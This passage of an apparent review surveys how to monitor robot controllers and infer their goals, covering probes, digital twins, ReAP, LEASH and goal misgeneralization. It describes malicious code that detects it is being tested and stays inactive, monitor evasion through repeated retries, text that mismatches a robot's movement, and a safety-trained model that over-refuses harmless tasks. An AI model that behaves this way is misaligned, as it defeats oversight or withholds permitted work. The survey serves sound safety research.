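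The text's influence can vary between outputs of the same model. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a driving model's reasoning with text that didn't fit the scene. The F-score for its navigation commands, such as which way to turn, fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. Reversing only the direction words in the model's own reasoning reduced it to 16.8%. But when the model plotted a path to a target, the wrong text increased the average error only from 1.83 metres to 2.00, and the reversed directions increased it to 1.88. Engineers therefore need to test the output that controls the vehicle, since testing the commands would have exaggerated the text's influence on the path.

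Lin and colleagues also trained a version that chooses its action first and explains it afterwards. Its F-score for navigation was 74.5%, slightly better than the version that reasons first. On a simulated robot-arm benchmark, the same change of order raised success from 67.1% to 69.2%. Developers who want better performance therefore have a reason to put the explanation after the choice of action, where it can't influence that choice. The explanation may still be accurate, because the network writes it with the chosen action as an input, but nobody can test it by editing the text and seeing whether the action changes. The hospital would instead have to check many explanations against what the robot did next.

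### Text that doesn't match the movement

A monitor can compare the text a robot generates with its movement throughout a run. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, did this for driving models, whose text describes the scene, gives a reason for a manoeuvre and names the manoeuvre. They used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether each part was consistent with the next and with the planned path. The results matched the majority view of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the comparison.

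One model, rewarded only for accurate paths, named a manoeuvre that matched its planned path in 73.6% of about 20,000 German road scenes, and all five comparisons were consistent in 43.4%. When Foutter and colleagues also rewarded consistency during training, these figures rose to 82.5% and 61.4%, while path error grew by about 4%. They point out that even perfect consistency would not prove that the text determines the car's path, because a network could compute the path without using the text and still write a matching account.

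A mismatch between a robot's stated plan and its movement is more informative than a match. Foutter and colleagues edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 images. Alpamayo-1.5, an openly available driving model, responded appropriately to the hazard in its text 16.9% of the time and in its planned path 15.4% of the time. It did both, with the text and path matching, in only 4.6% of cases. For one image with a cyclist, the model wrote that the car would yield but planned a path that steered without slowing down. The model trained for consistency did somewhat better, at 7.6%. None of the models had been trained on AI-generated images, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary driving. They do show that plausible text can accompany a dangerous movement in unfamiliar conditions, which is when a hospital would most want to rely on the text. A mismatch would be a good reason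 to slow the delivery robot, even before anyone knows whether the text or the movement reflects its goal.

Some newer designs produce no text while they run. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) describes a model that reasons in internal vectors to avoid the delay of writing sentences. A monitor for such a robot has to examine the network itself.

### Decoding a goal from activations

A neural network turns its inputs into actions through layers of intermediate numbers, known as activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read a particular fact from them. For each candidate goal *k*, the probe has a list of weights, w_k. It multiplies each activation by the corresponding weight and adds the results:

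score for goal *k* = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations. Taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total turns the scores into goal probabilities. Engineers find the weights by training the probe on runs whose destinations they know, and they leave the controller unchanged.

Suppose the delivery robot's network had only two activations, with values 2 and 1. The probe's weights are (1, 0) for the pharmacy, (0, 1) for the laundry and (−1, 2) for the treatment room. The scores are 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A real network has thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

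Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes on a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the program would later move onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the program would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each probe took 32 activations as input and had 160 weights, so it had little capacity to work out a plan itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. This comparison is essential because a probe adds to goal recognition only if it predicts better than an outside observer.

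Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the controller uses the information the probe detects. Suppose the floor outside the treatment room is blue. The robot's activations will probably contain some trace of the colour the camera records, and a probe could use that trace to predict that the treatment room is the robot's goal. But the controller might ignore the colour, in which case the probe would fail when the hospital changed the floor, even though the robot behaved as before.

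Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar gap in vision-language-action models. Linear probes could easily decode the instruction from all five models they studied. But on a set of tasks that the scene made obvious, one of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 99.2% of the time with an instruction and 96.0% without one. On tasks where the same scene suited several goals, removing the instruction cut its success from 98.8% to 12.0%. A probe that decodes the instruction therefore gives the monitor information it already has, and may not show what the robot is pursuing. Probes trained on ordinary deliveries are especially likely to detect the assigned task instead of the robot's goal, because the two are nearly always the same in those deliveries.

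### Changing the activations

In an intervention, engineers change the information to test whether the controller uses it. In the example above, they could add the treatment-room weights (−1, 2) to the activations (2, 1). The activations become (1, 3), and the probe's probability for the treatment room rises from 9% to 87%. If the robot then heads for the treatment room in simulation, the change has affected its route. If it still drives to the pharmacy, the probe has probably found information that the controller doesn't use.

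Bush and colleagues did this in Sokoban levels that had a short solution and a long one. The program normally took the short one, so they added probe weights to its activations to try to make it take the long one. When they targeted the program's own route, it switched in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. When they targeted the route of a box, it switched in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size also produced the long solution in 4% to 34% of cases, so without this control, a weak result could have been mistaken for evidence of a plan. The researchers designed the levels for this test, and the program doesn't control a physical machine.

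Grant and colleagues recorded a robot model's activations during one task, then used them to replace large parts of its activations in another scene with a different instruction. The model π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. The figure was 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, so the method's success depends heavily on how a model is built.

Grant and colleagues also tested a physical robot arm. Inserted activations redirected it to the recorded task in all 26 trials with one arrangement and 18 of 26 with another, while random changes never did. The researchers then moved the target block by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm still repeated the recorded motions and closed its gripper on empty air or on whatever block was now in the old position. The activations encoded a location, although an observer would naturally have labelled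 them "pick up the block". Similarly, tests may not distinguish a delivery robot's goal of going to the pharmacy from a goal of going to the third door on the left unless the pharmacy has moved.

Other internal signals affect how a robot moves without determining where it goes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed the behaviour of a simulated robot and a physical arm through internal directions that correspond to properties such as speed. A monitor couldn't tell from speed alone whether a robot was heading for the laundry or the treatment room. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) is more relevant to identifying goals. It transfers activations between runs to find where newer versions of these models process changes in the wording of an instruction.

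Interventions only partly solve the problem with probes. A large change can push a network into a state it would never reach by itself, and its response may reveal little about normal operation. A successful change shows that a signal can redirect the robot, but other signals may control it on most runs. The results also apply only to one version of the network, so engineers would have to repeat the probes and interventions after every update. Still, a hospital should give more weight to a probe that has passed an intervention test than to one with high accuracy alone.

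### How much internal access improves prediction

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) measured how much access to a program's internals helps in predicting its actions. They trained four types of program to play Sokoban, then trained separate neural networks to predict each program's next five moves. A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right. The comparison networks saw only the current board and move, while the others also saw information from inside the program.

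The benefit was largest when the program made an explicit plan. MuZero simulates possible futures before each move, and access to the most-explored one raised prediction accuracy from 40% to 87%. Accuracy wasn't higher partly because MuZero plans again at every step and may change its plan. The gain was similar for Thinker, a program that learns how to plan. But the 40% is a rather weak baseline for goal recognition because the comparison networks weren't given the moves that led to the current position.

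Activations helped only moderately. One of the other two programs, DRC, is the type in which Bush and colleagues later found plans. The other, IMPALA, shows no sign of planning, yet its activations also improved the predictions. They may simply describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Better prediction from activations is therefore not enough to show that a controller has a plan. (Running a copy of DRC or IMPALA in an accurate simulation worked better than reading its activations.)

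Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the program would stand on it within five moves. For DRC and IMPALA, activations didn't improve these predictions. The square had no effect on the reward, so the programs probably didn't learn to represent it. A treatment room could be like the blue square for a delivery robot whose training never penalised entering one. The robot might enter the room on its way to something else, with nothing in its activations marking the room as forbidden. A low probability from a probe should therefore not reduce the estimated risk until engineers have tested the probe on runs in which the robot enters the room, at least in simulation.

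## Predicting a robot's actions and harms before they happen

A probe that finds "pharmacy" in a robot's network gives the monitor a destination, but it doesn't show what the robot will do on the way. Engineers can predict that by starting a simulation of the robot from its present position, running it faster than real time, and seeing where it goes and what it hits. If the simulation ran at ten times real time (an invented figure), it would cover the delivery robot's 30-second trip from the junction to the treatment-room door in three seconds, leaving staff 27 seconds to act. Other programs don't simulate the robot, but use a camera image and its next few commands to estimate whether it is about to fail or do harm. Neither approach needs a list of candidate goals.

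### Two robots carrying a load

Cioroaica and colleagues based their 2022 proposal on simulation. In their example, two robots of different types are carrying a load together when an obstacle approaches. The robots must quickly agree on a manoeuvre, and a software update may have planted malicious code in either one.

The process has three phases. In the first, each robot collects live sensor data and selects simplified models of itself that suit the situation. One model may represent only the timing of the robot's software, and another only the messages between its components. The models range in detail from a table of inputs and outputs to a full implementation. Once a model receives live data from a particular robot, it becomes that robot's digital twin.

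In the second phase, computers in the cloud run the twins of both robots together, faster than real time, and record how the pair would react. A program called the Safety Evaluator compares these records with a list of safety claims and safety goals. A safety goal here is a requirement, such as keeping the load level, rather than the outcome a robot is pursuing. The proposed system can therefore predict and check behaviour without identifying either robot's goal.

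In the third phase, the robots receive the approved behaviour as a range of acceptable values, along with a minimum set of safe reactions in case an obstacle suddenly appears. Each robot makes the final decision itself, because the danger depends on its immediate circumstances. If no available behaviour meets the requirements, the controller switches to a fail-safe mode.

A monitor then compares what the robots do with the approved prediction. It often has no access to the inside of software bought from another company, so it records the name, type and order of events at the software's interfaces. The most useful are decision events, which are commands from one component to another, such as to increase speed. At the junction, the approved prediction would contain the command "straight on". If the controller issued "turn left" instead, the monitor could detect the difference before the robot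 moved, whereas the detour calculation needs a few metres of movement. But a bed blocking the corridor could cause the same mismatch as a planted fault.

The robots also store approved behaviour and reuse it immediately in similar situations. This saves time, but whether it is safe depends on how the monitor measures similarity. For example, two noon runs through the same crowded corridor may look nearly identical to the monitor even though the treatment-room door is open on only one.

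### Keeping the software from recognising the test

Cioroaica and colleagues require that the software be unable to detect that it is being evaluated, because malicious code that detected a test could hide what it does. Fast simulation makes this harder to ensure. The code could detect that it had been in a certain state more often than a real robot could have been, and stay inactive until the test was over. The usual defence is a sandbox, an isolated environment that stops software from measuring the passage of time, but at high speed this takes a lot of computation. Cioroaica and colleagues propose running simplified models that each cover one aspect of the behaviour, which they think could prevent detection with less computation.

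*Predictive Simulation within the Process of Building Trust* (2022) describes a version that runs only the digital twin and never the suspect software, so malicious code has no chance to detect the simulation. This works only if the twin behaves like the software. Suppliers would deliver each function with a simplified model, which engineers would base on their understanding of how the component behaves. Nobody has that understanding of a neural network, and a supplier who had planted a logic bomb would be unlikely to include it in the model. If the bomb were left out, the robot's behaviour would pass the simulation in exactly the case the proposal was designed for, and the hospital would have to rely on the later comparison with real events.

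Running the network itself in simulation avoids this gap. A frozen network with no memory cannot track how often it has been in a state, but it may respond differently to simulated camera images than to real ones. Simulation also worked better than reading activations for some of the Sokoban-playing programs. The hospital should therefore simulate the controller itself if the supplier allows it, and use simplified models only for the parts it cannot run.

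The 2022 paper doesn't report how often the Safety Evaluator would be right. Cioroaica and colleagues were still implementing the framework on FERAL, a simulation platform that could already test how collaborating control programs avoid stationary obstacles. They planned a qualitative feasibility study, followed by a quantitative study. They also listed seven open problems, including how much detail the models need and which safe reactions should accompany each prediction.

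### Goals and anti-goals in a vehicle platoon

A safety evaluator needs explicit statements of what should happen (goals) and what shouldn't (anti-goals). In *Goals within Trust-based Digital Ecosystems*, Cioroaica, Purohit and colleagues arrange these statements in three levels, where an anti-goal opposes a goal at the same level. Their main example is a platoon, a group of vehicles that drive close together to reduce air resistance and save fuel.

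| Level | Goal | Anti-goal |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Reduce carbon emissions | Increase emissions or costs |
| Tactical | Plan a platoon when vehicles request one | Distribute several programs that do harm only in combination |
| Operational | Send the other vehicles a target acceleration when overtaking | Accelerate suddenly |

Each goal follows a sentence template so that a program can eventually process it. An operational goal names the component, its response, the event that triggers the response and the context. Engineers derive goals from the top down, starting with a policy such as lower emissions and ending with a function in a particular vehicle. They trace anti-goals from the bottom up, starting with the operational anti-goal, which describes what an attack does. The tactical anti-goal describes how the attacker does it, and the strategic anti-goal describes why.

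Suppose a simulation shows that a program in one vehicle responds late to a command to reduce acceleration, which could cause a crash in the platoon. An analyst would record the late response as an operational anti-goal, look for related behaviour in other vehicles, and try to infer a tactic and then a motive.

Each of these inferences is a form of goal recognition, and the evidence becomes weaker at every level. An overloaded processor can also cause a late response. The scheme has no probabilities and no rule for how many operational anti-goals amount to a tactic. Its levels also overlap, since the car industry examples list faster acceleration in a platoon as both an operational and a strategic anti-goal.

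The operational level is more useful because people can apply it without knowing the motive. A hospital could define "enters the treatment room during a procedure" as an anti-goal and check every simulated run for it. The paper reserves the term "anti-goal" for intended malicious faults, but the check works just as well when a misaligned scanner sends the robot there. The check also requires less knowledge than the risk formula, because the hospital has to list only the outcomes it wants to prevent, not every goal the robot might pursue. However, it will miss any harm that is not on the list.

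### A declared twin as the standard

A robot can declare what it should do next, so that engineers don't have to work it out. *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica, 2023) proposes that a drone send a digital twin of itself to another drone before they work together. The twin is a state machine with 23 states, such as "object detection", "lane changing" and "emergency brake", and a set of permitted moves between them. The second drone compares the first drone's behaviour with its twin. If they match, it relies on the first drone more. If they don't, it keeps away, slows down or stops.

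Iqbal and colleagues build safety rules into the twin, because a twin whose declared behaviour was dangerous would be a poor standard. One rule requires at least 40 metres between drones, and another requires more distance in bad weather. They derive such rules using systems-theoretic process analysis, a method for identifying commands that would be dangerous for the controller to give, omit or give at the wrong time. The method doesn't produce probabilities, so it can't supply the probability of harm in the risk formula.

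One of the paper's two use cases is a hospital where a ground robot carries medicines or test samples inside a building and a drone carries them between buildings. It shows how the method would apply to collaborating drones but reports no detection rates.

A declared twin detects a wrong turn only if it is specific enough. The state machine contains "left turn" and "right turn", so a drone that turned towards the wrong building would still be making a permitted move. The twin also broadcasts the drone's future positions, calculated from its speed and remaining waypoints, which would reveal the error. In effect, the drone declares its goal, and the other drone only has to check whether its movements fit. For the delivery robot, checking movements against a declared goal is much easier than working out which of three destinations it is heading for. Three metres into the service passage, a robot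 that has declared the pharmacy already has a detour of six metres. The monitor can raise an alert without knowing where the robot is going, but it needs the other candidate goals to judge how dangerous the deviation is.

A robot can also simulate the consequences of its own actions. *Towards Trusting the Ethical Evolution of Autonomous Dynamic Ecosystems*, by Cioroaica, Buhnova and Tomur, cites Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), who used internal models and predicted consequences to choose the actions of a "minimally ethical robot". The paper proposes that a machine simulate itself and those around it, report any deviation as an anti-goal, and correct the decision before it takes effect. The machine might also step in to protect someone else, for example when a smart home predicts a danger to a blind person. This is another vision paper without results. Self-simulation also has a weakness for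 the delivery robot. If its scanner is misaligned, the simulation will start from the wrong position, and the robot may approve its own wrong turn. A separate monitor should therefore use position data from another source.

### Predicting failure from an image and the next actions

All these schemes need someone to write the rules or the models. In *REAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) instead train a monitor, ReAP, on recorded runs. It is for robot arms whose controllers propose a short batch of actions at a time, as many vision-language-action models do.

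ReAP has two risk models, a detector and a predictor. The detector turns the current camera image into a compact list of numbers and uses it to calculate a failure score between 0 and 1. The predictor takes the same information plus the proposed actions and estimates what the list will be after the robot carries them out. The last part of the detector converts this predicted list into a second score. ReAP raises an alarm if either score reaches its threshold, which Liu and colleagues set using successful runs.

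Training requires only a label for whether each run succeeded. Every image from a successful run gets a target score of 0. In a failed run, the target rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. People therefore don't have to mark when each failure began, but the targets can be badly wrong. If the arm knocks over a cup one second into a 20-second run, the target at that moment is only about 0.05, although the task may already be lost.

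Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on four controllers in simulation. Their main measure averages two figures. The first is the share of a failed run that remains when the first alarm sounds, counted as zero if the monitor misses the failure. The second is the share of successful runs without a false alarm. A monitor that never sounds an alarm scores 0.5, as does one that sounds an alarm at the start of every run, so only the amount above 0.5 reflects skill.

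| Controller | Best other monitor | Detector alone | Predictor alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.622 | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.701 |
| π0 | 0.758 | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.780 |
| π0.5 | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.578 | 0.626 | 0.640 | 0.651 |

ReAP had the highest score in all four tests, but most of its advantage over an uninformed monitor came from the detector, which ignores the proposed actions. Adding the predictor raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.03.

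The predictor does use the actions. When Liu and colleagues gave it actions from a different run of the same task, its score with OpenVLA fell from 0.683 to 0.618. Retraining it with every action set to zero lowered its score to 0.520, but that drop probably exaggerates how much the actions matter. A predictor without action data could have scored about 0.671 by leaving the detector's list of numbers unchanged, so the retrained version must also have learned poorly.

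ReAP also monitored a physical robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. It scored higher than the other monitors on the plates (0.818) and the cubes (0.718), but on the cloth it scored 0.603, below the 0.624 of a monitor that uses the controller's internal signals. The detector took about 10 milliseconds per image, and the predictor added about 14 milliseconds to each batch of actions, so ReAP is fast enough to use while the robot is working. The alarms didn't stop or change the robot's movements, so the tests don't show whether a warning would have prevented a failure.

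ReAP predicts task failure, not harm. A robot can fail harmlessly by dropping a cube onto a table, or succeed in putting a knife in the right drawer after carrying it over somebody's hand. A hospital could instead train the same program on harmful and harmless runs, but it would have almost no harmful ones. Task failures were much more common in the simulated tests, where the controllers failed in about 20% to 52% of runs.

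### Checking each action for harm

General-purpose AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 can now control robot arms directly. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) measures how often these models cause harm when they do so. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a physical arm. Some tasks are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone into water. In others, the robot has to find a safe route, react when a cat jumps into the laundry basket, ignore a malicious note, or remember that a pan was on the heat. People judged the outcomes and counted potential harm, such as moving a knife over a hand, as well as actual harm.

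The same paper proposes a safety layer, also called LEASH, with three checks. The first reviews the instruction before the robot starts, the second reviews each proposed action, and the third reviews opening the gripper and pouring, which may be impossible to undo. For each check, a fast decision model receives the camera images, a short history and a written safety policy, and returns a safety score. If the score is too low, LEASH blocks the action and the controlling model, which also receives the policy, has to propose another.

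The table shows how often the robot did harm.

| Controlling model | Simulation, without LEASH | Simulation, with LEASH | Physical arm, without LEASH | Physical arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
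| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |

The simulated figures are stronger evidence because each covers 276 runs. On the physical arm, each model attempted each of the 13 tasks only once, so a model with no harmful runs could still have a true rate as high as 21%. Together, the four models that reached zero went from 12 harmful runs in 52 to none. This is more convincing than any one model's result, although all four faced the same 13 tasks.

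With LEASH, the same four models each completed 11 of the 13 physical tasks safely, so their safety didn't come from refusing everything. They failed to complete the other two, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing somebody a small knife, with or without LEASH. Zhu and colleagues found that models were more cautious around people on the physical arm than in simulation, so simulated tests may overstate how useful a robot will be near staff.

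Zhu and colleagues did not test each part of LEASH separately because they considered it too expensive, so it is unclear how much the three checks contributed. In their simulation records, the first check blocked about half of the harmful tasks and the controlling model refused the rest, so the written policy may have prevented much of the harm. The checks added little time. For the two GPT models with the least simulated harm, LEASH lengthened the average run from 245 to 249 seconds.

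### Recognising a danger and responding to it

Blocking an action is only useful if the robot then does something sensible. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose a sensible response, but did not use robots. The models were given 1,632 tasks with images. The images came from generated videos because many dangerous events are too rare to record and too risky to stage. Each model had to choose a response, such as proceeding, refusing, taking precautions or calling a person. It also had to identify the danger and propose the next action. Another AI model graded the answers and agreed with human experts 93% to 94% of the time.

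Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall results, with completely correct answers on 56.1% of single-image tasks and 61.5% of sequence tasks. On sequences that required precautions, it recognised the need for them in 69% of cases. It correctly identified the danger in 93% of those cases, but proposed an inadequate response in 20% of the cases where it had identified the danger. Only about half of its answers on these sequences were therefore completely correct, even though the grading accepted a response that covered just half of the required precautions.

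Training on safety examples reduced some errors and increased others. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 examples. The trained model no longer tried to recover by itself when a person was needed, but it called for a person in 55.6% of the cases it could have handled alone, up from 7.1% before training. It also restricted 71.9% of the harmless tasks in the sequences. On a ward, such a robot would often stop and wait for a nurse when nothing was wrong.

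### What goals add to the prediction

The tests with robot arms are a good argument for leaving goals out of the prediction. In one run, GPT-6 Astra put a cup of milk in the right basket but carried it over a power strip on the way. A goal recogniser would have identified the goal correctly and detected nothing unusual. In other runs, the robot did harm because its assigned task was harmful. Excluding GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, which often moved erratically, the published rates imply about 119 harmful runs without LEASH. Zhu and colleagues found only one in which the other models had followed a planted instruction. Goal prediction would therefore have prevented very little of this harm. However, the benchmark wasn't designed to include controllers with hidden goals, so it can't show how common or dangerous they are.

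ReAP's predictor covers only the actions in the current batch, so it is open to a common objection to goal-free prediction, that it misses harm beyond its time horizon. For the delivery robot, its range would be as short as that of a projection of the robot's motion. The detector can warn of harm further ahead, because training links early images to the eventual outcome. With three of the four simulated controllers, ReAP's first alarm came on average less than halfway through a failed run, even when missed failures counted as alarms at the end. A detector could similarly learn that a turn into the service passage often ends badly, but it would need examples of bad endings. It would also keep raising the alarm after the treatment room was empty, unless something in the image showed the change.

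Software agents can also cause delayed harm. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to make one project run, which breaks other programs that need the old version. Simulating many steps ahead is unreliable in such settings, so the paper's program, SafePred, uses a language model to predict the next state of the screen and, separately, to describe the likely long-term effect in words. The paper reports that agents were safe in over 97.6% of cases on two benchmarks. One benchmark consists entirely of attacks that the paper classifies as short-term risks, so its results don't measure long-term prediction.

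Critics also object that goal-free prediction can't explain why an action is wrong, which is true of ReAP but not of every program. ReAP returns only scores, but SafePred lists the rules that an action would violate and explains each violation, and the models in *EmbodiSafety* could often identify the danger. However, SafePred and these models don't show what the robot is trying to achieve by the action.

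A check that evaluates each action separately is more likely to let an unsafe one through when a robot keeps trying. Zhu and colleagues report that weaker models proposed more unsafe actions under LEASH and that some of those actions got through. Suppose a check misses 5% of unsafe actions, and the delivery robot tries ten different ways of reaching the treatment room. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is about 40%. The check doesn't take earlier attempts into account. A monitor that estimates goals would assign a higher probability after each attempt to the robot heading for the treatment room, and staff could lock the door or switch the robot off.

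Most of these programs also depend on knowing the assigned task, which LEASH and SafePred both receive as an input. When Cui and colleagues removed the instruction and left only the images, the share of completely correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 57.4% to 30.7% on sequences and from 50.3% to 13.2% on single images. Some of this drop was inevitable, since a model can't refuse a harmful request it hasn't seen. But the drop means these programs partly use the assigned task in place of the robot's goal, which can mislead them when the two differ. For example, if the delivery robot's instruction is "return medicines to the pharmacy", a left turn may look like an ordinary way round a crowd.

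For a robot arm at a table, the hospital should start with checks on each action, because harm usually follows an action within seconds and often occurs while the arm is doing its assigned task. The delivery robot needs these checks too, but it also needs goal prediction, because its most serious danger is 30 metres past the junction.

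## When behaviour does not reveal the goal

A monitor can record every movement the delivery robot makes and still be wrong about where it is going. Several goals may fit the same movements, or the true goal may be missing from the monitor's list. The controller may have learned a goal that matched the assigned task only in training, and it may switch goals halfway or have no stable goal at all. An attacker may also want to hide the robot's destination. More accurate position data would not solve any of these problems, but each has at least a partial remedy.

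### Several goals behind the same actions

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. It represents the goal as a reward function, which scores each situation or action, and assumes that the agent acts to get a high total score. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions for which an observed policy is the best possible. This set is large and always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy equally good. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, but this doesn't show that the chosen function is the right one.

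More observations help only partly. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found that several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data. Some differences between these functions are harmless, such as doubling every reward, which changes no decision. Observing the same agent in different surroundings can help tell other reward functions apart, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) found in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for agents whose choices include a particular kind of randomness. For example, observing the robot in a simulated building with the pharmacy on the right would distinguish "go to the pharmacy" from "go to the third door on the left".

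Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified an ambiguity that new surroundings don't necessarily remove. An agent's policy depends on its reward function and on how well or badly it plans:

policy = planner(reward function)

The observer sees only the robot's policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any goal. A robot that turns towards the treatment room may want to go there and be planning well, or it may want to stay away and always choose the worst action for that goal. Both explanations predict this turn and every later movement.

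Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds almost nothing to that length. Some of the simplest descriptions also reveal nothing about the goal, such as a reward of zero paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must add an assumption that cannot come from observation, for example about how the agent plans.

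β is the monitor's assumption about how efficiently the robot will act. The formula also works with a negative β, in which case a detour counts as evidence for a goal. With β at −0.5, the monitor would give the pharmacy a probability of 96.9% after the turn at the junction, instead of 31.6%, and the treatment room 0.1%, instead of 15.9%.

Risk assessment only needs to distinguish goals that lead to different predicted harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this ambiguity tolerance. An application tolerates an ambiguity if reward functions that the data cannot separate always give the same result. In the junction example, the pharmacy and the laundry have the same probability of harm, so any split of their combined 84.1% gives the same risk of 0.00033.

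The robot whose goal is to enter the treatment room and the one that tries to avoid it but plans badly also pose the same risk, since both go in. A hospital that wants to know where its robot will go can ignore the difference. The difference matters for the machines that concerned Armstrong and Mindermann, which learn what people want in order to serve them, because confusing a goal with its opposite would be disastrous there. Their argument also assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and a hospital with that knowledge could already predict what the robot will do. The hospital's difficulty is that it has seen the robot in only a few situations, and goals that lead to the same behaviour in all of them may lead to very different harm in the next.

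### A goal missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides by a sum over the listed goals, so their probabilities add up to 100% even when they all fit the robot's path badly. Suppose the robot is going to a lift at the far end of the service passage, and the lift is not on the list. The robot drives ten metres past the treatment-room door. Its detour for the treatment room is now 20 metres, ten out and ten back, and its detours for the pharmacy and the laundry are much longer. With β at 0.5 per metre, the monitor gives the treatment room a probability of almost 100%.

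A recogniser that accepts or rejects each goal separately can avoid this error by rejecting them all, but a single irrelevant action can make it reject the true goal too. Zhang and colleagues' probabilistic framework for hierarchical tasks tolerates irrelevant actions, but may therefore take longer to detect that an agent is pursuing an unlisted goal.

The hospital can add an "other" category to the list. In this example, it could start at 1%, taken from the pharmacy's share. Any path would be as likely under "other" as a path with an eight-metre detour would be under a listed goal. Three metres into the service passage, "other" would have a probability of only 0.1%. It would overtake the treatment room about five metres past the door and reach 99.5% at ten metres. Eight metres is a compromise, because a smaller figure would detect an unlisted goal sooner but cause more false suspicions when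 the robot was driving round a bed.

The new category also needs a harm figure. If the hospital gave it the same figure as an ordinary delivery, the estimated risk ten metres past the door would be about 0.00002. That is less than half the risk before the turn, even though nobody knows where the robot is going. Until somebody has checked, it would be safer to assume that an unlisted goal is at least as harmful as the worst listed one.

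A test of fit checks whether any listed goal explains the robot's path well. Staff know where past runs ended, so they can calculate how long a detour the robot took on each. If the detour was under 12 metres on 99% of them, the monitor could raise an alert whenever the detour was over 12 metres for every listed goal. The test does not need a starting probability for unlisted goals, but it would raise a false alert on about 1% of ordinary runs, or once every two days at fifty runs a day. Neither the test nor the "other" category can detect an unlisted goal while the route to it is the same as the route to a listed one.

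### A goal that matched the task only in training

A controller may keep its skills in new conditions but use them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) first demonstrated this failure experimentally. The researchers trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The goals "get the coin" and "run to the right" had predicted the same behaviour throughout training, and the networks had apparently learned to run to the right.

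The success rate alone can hide this failure, because the character sometimes runs into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the results by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that placing coins throughout the right-hand fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues needed more variety in another test, in which they trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. The mouse continued to favour that corner until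 they spread the cheese over quite a large area of the training mazes. For the delivery robot, engineers could move the pharmacy, its sign and nearby furniture in some simulated training runs, but they would have to guess which coincidences the controller might otherwise learn.

While the coin is in its usual place, an outside observer can't tell which goal the agent has learned. Once somebody moves the coin, a monitor that lists both goals can tell them apart as soon as the character runs past it. The hospital's list of goals should therefore include rooms and likely substitutes for the assigned task, such as "reach the green sign". Staff should also watch the robot more closely after moving anything it might use as a landmark.

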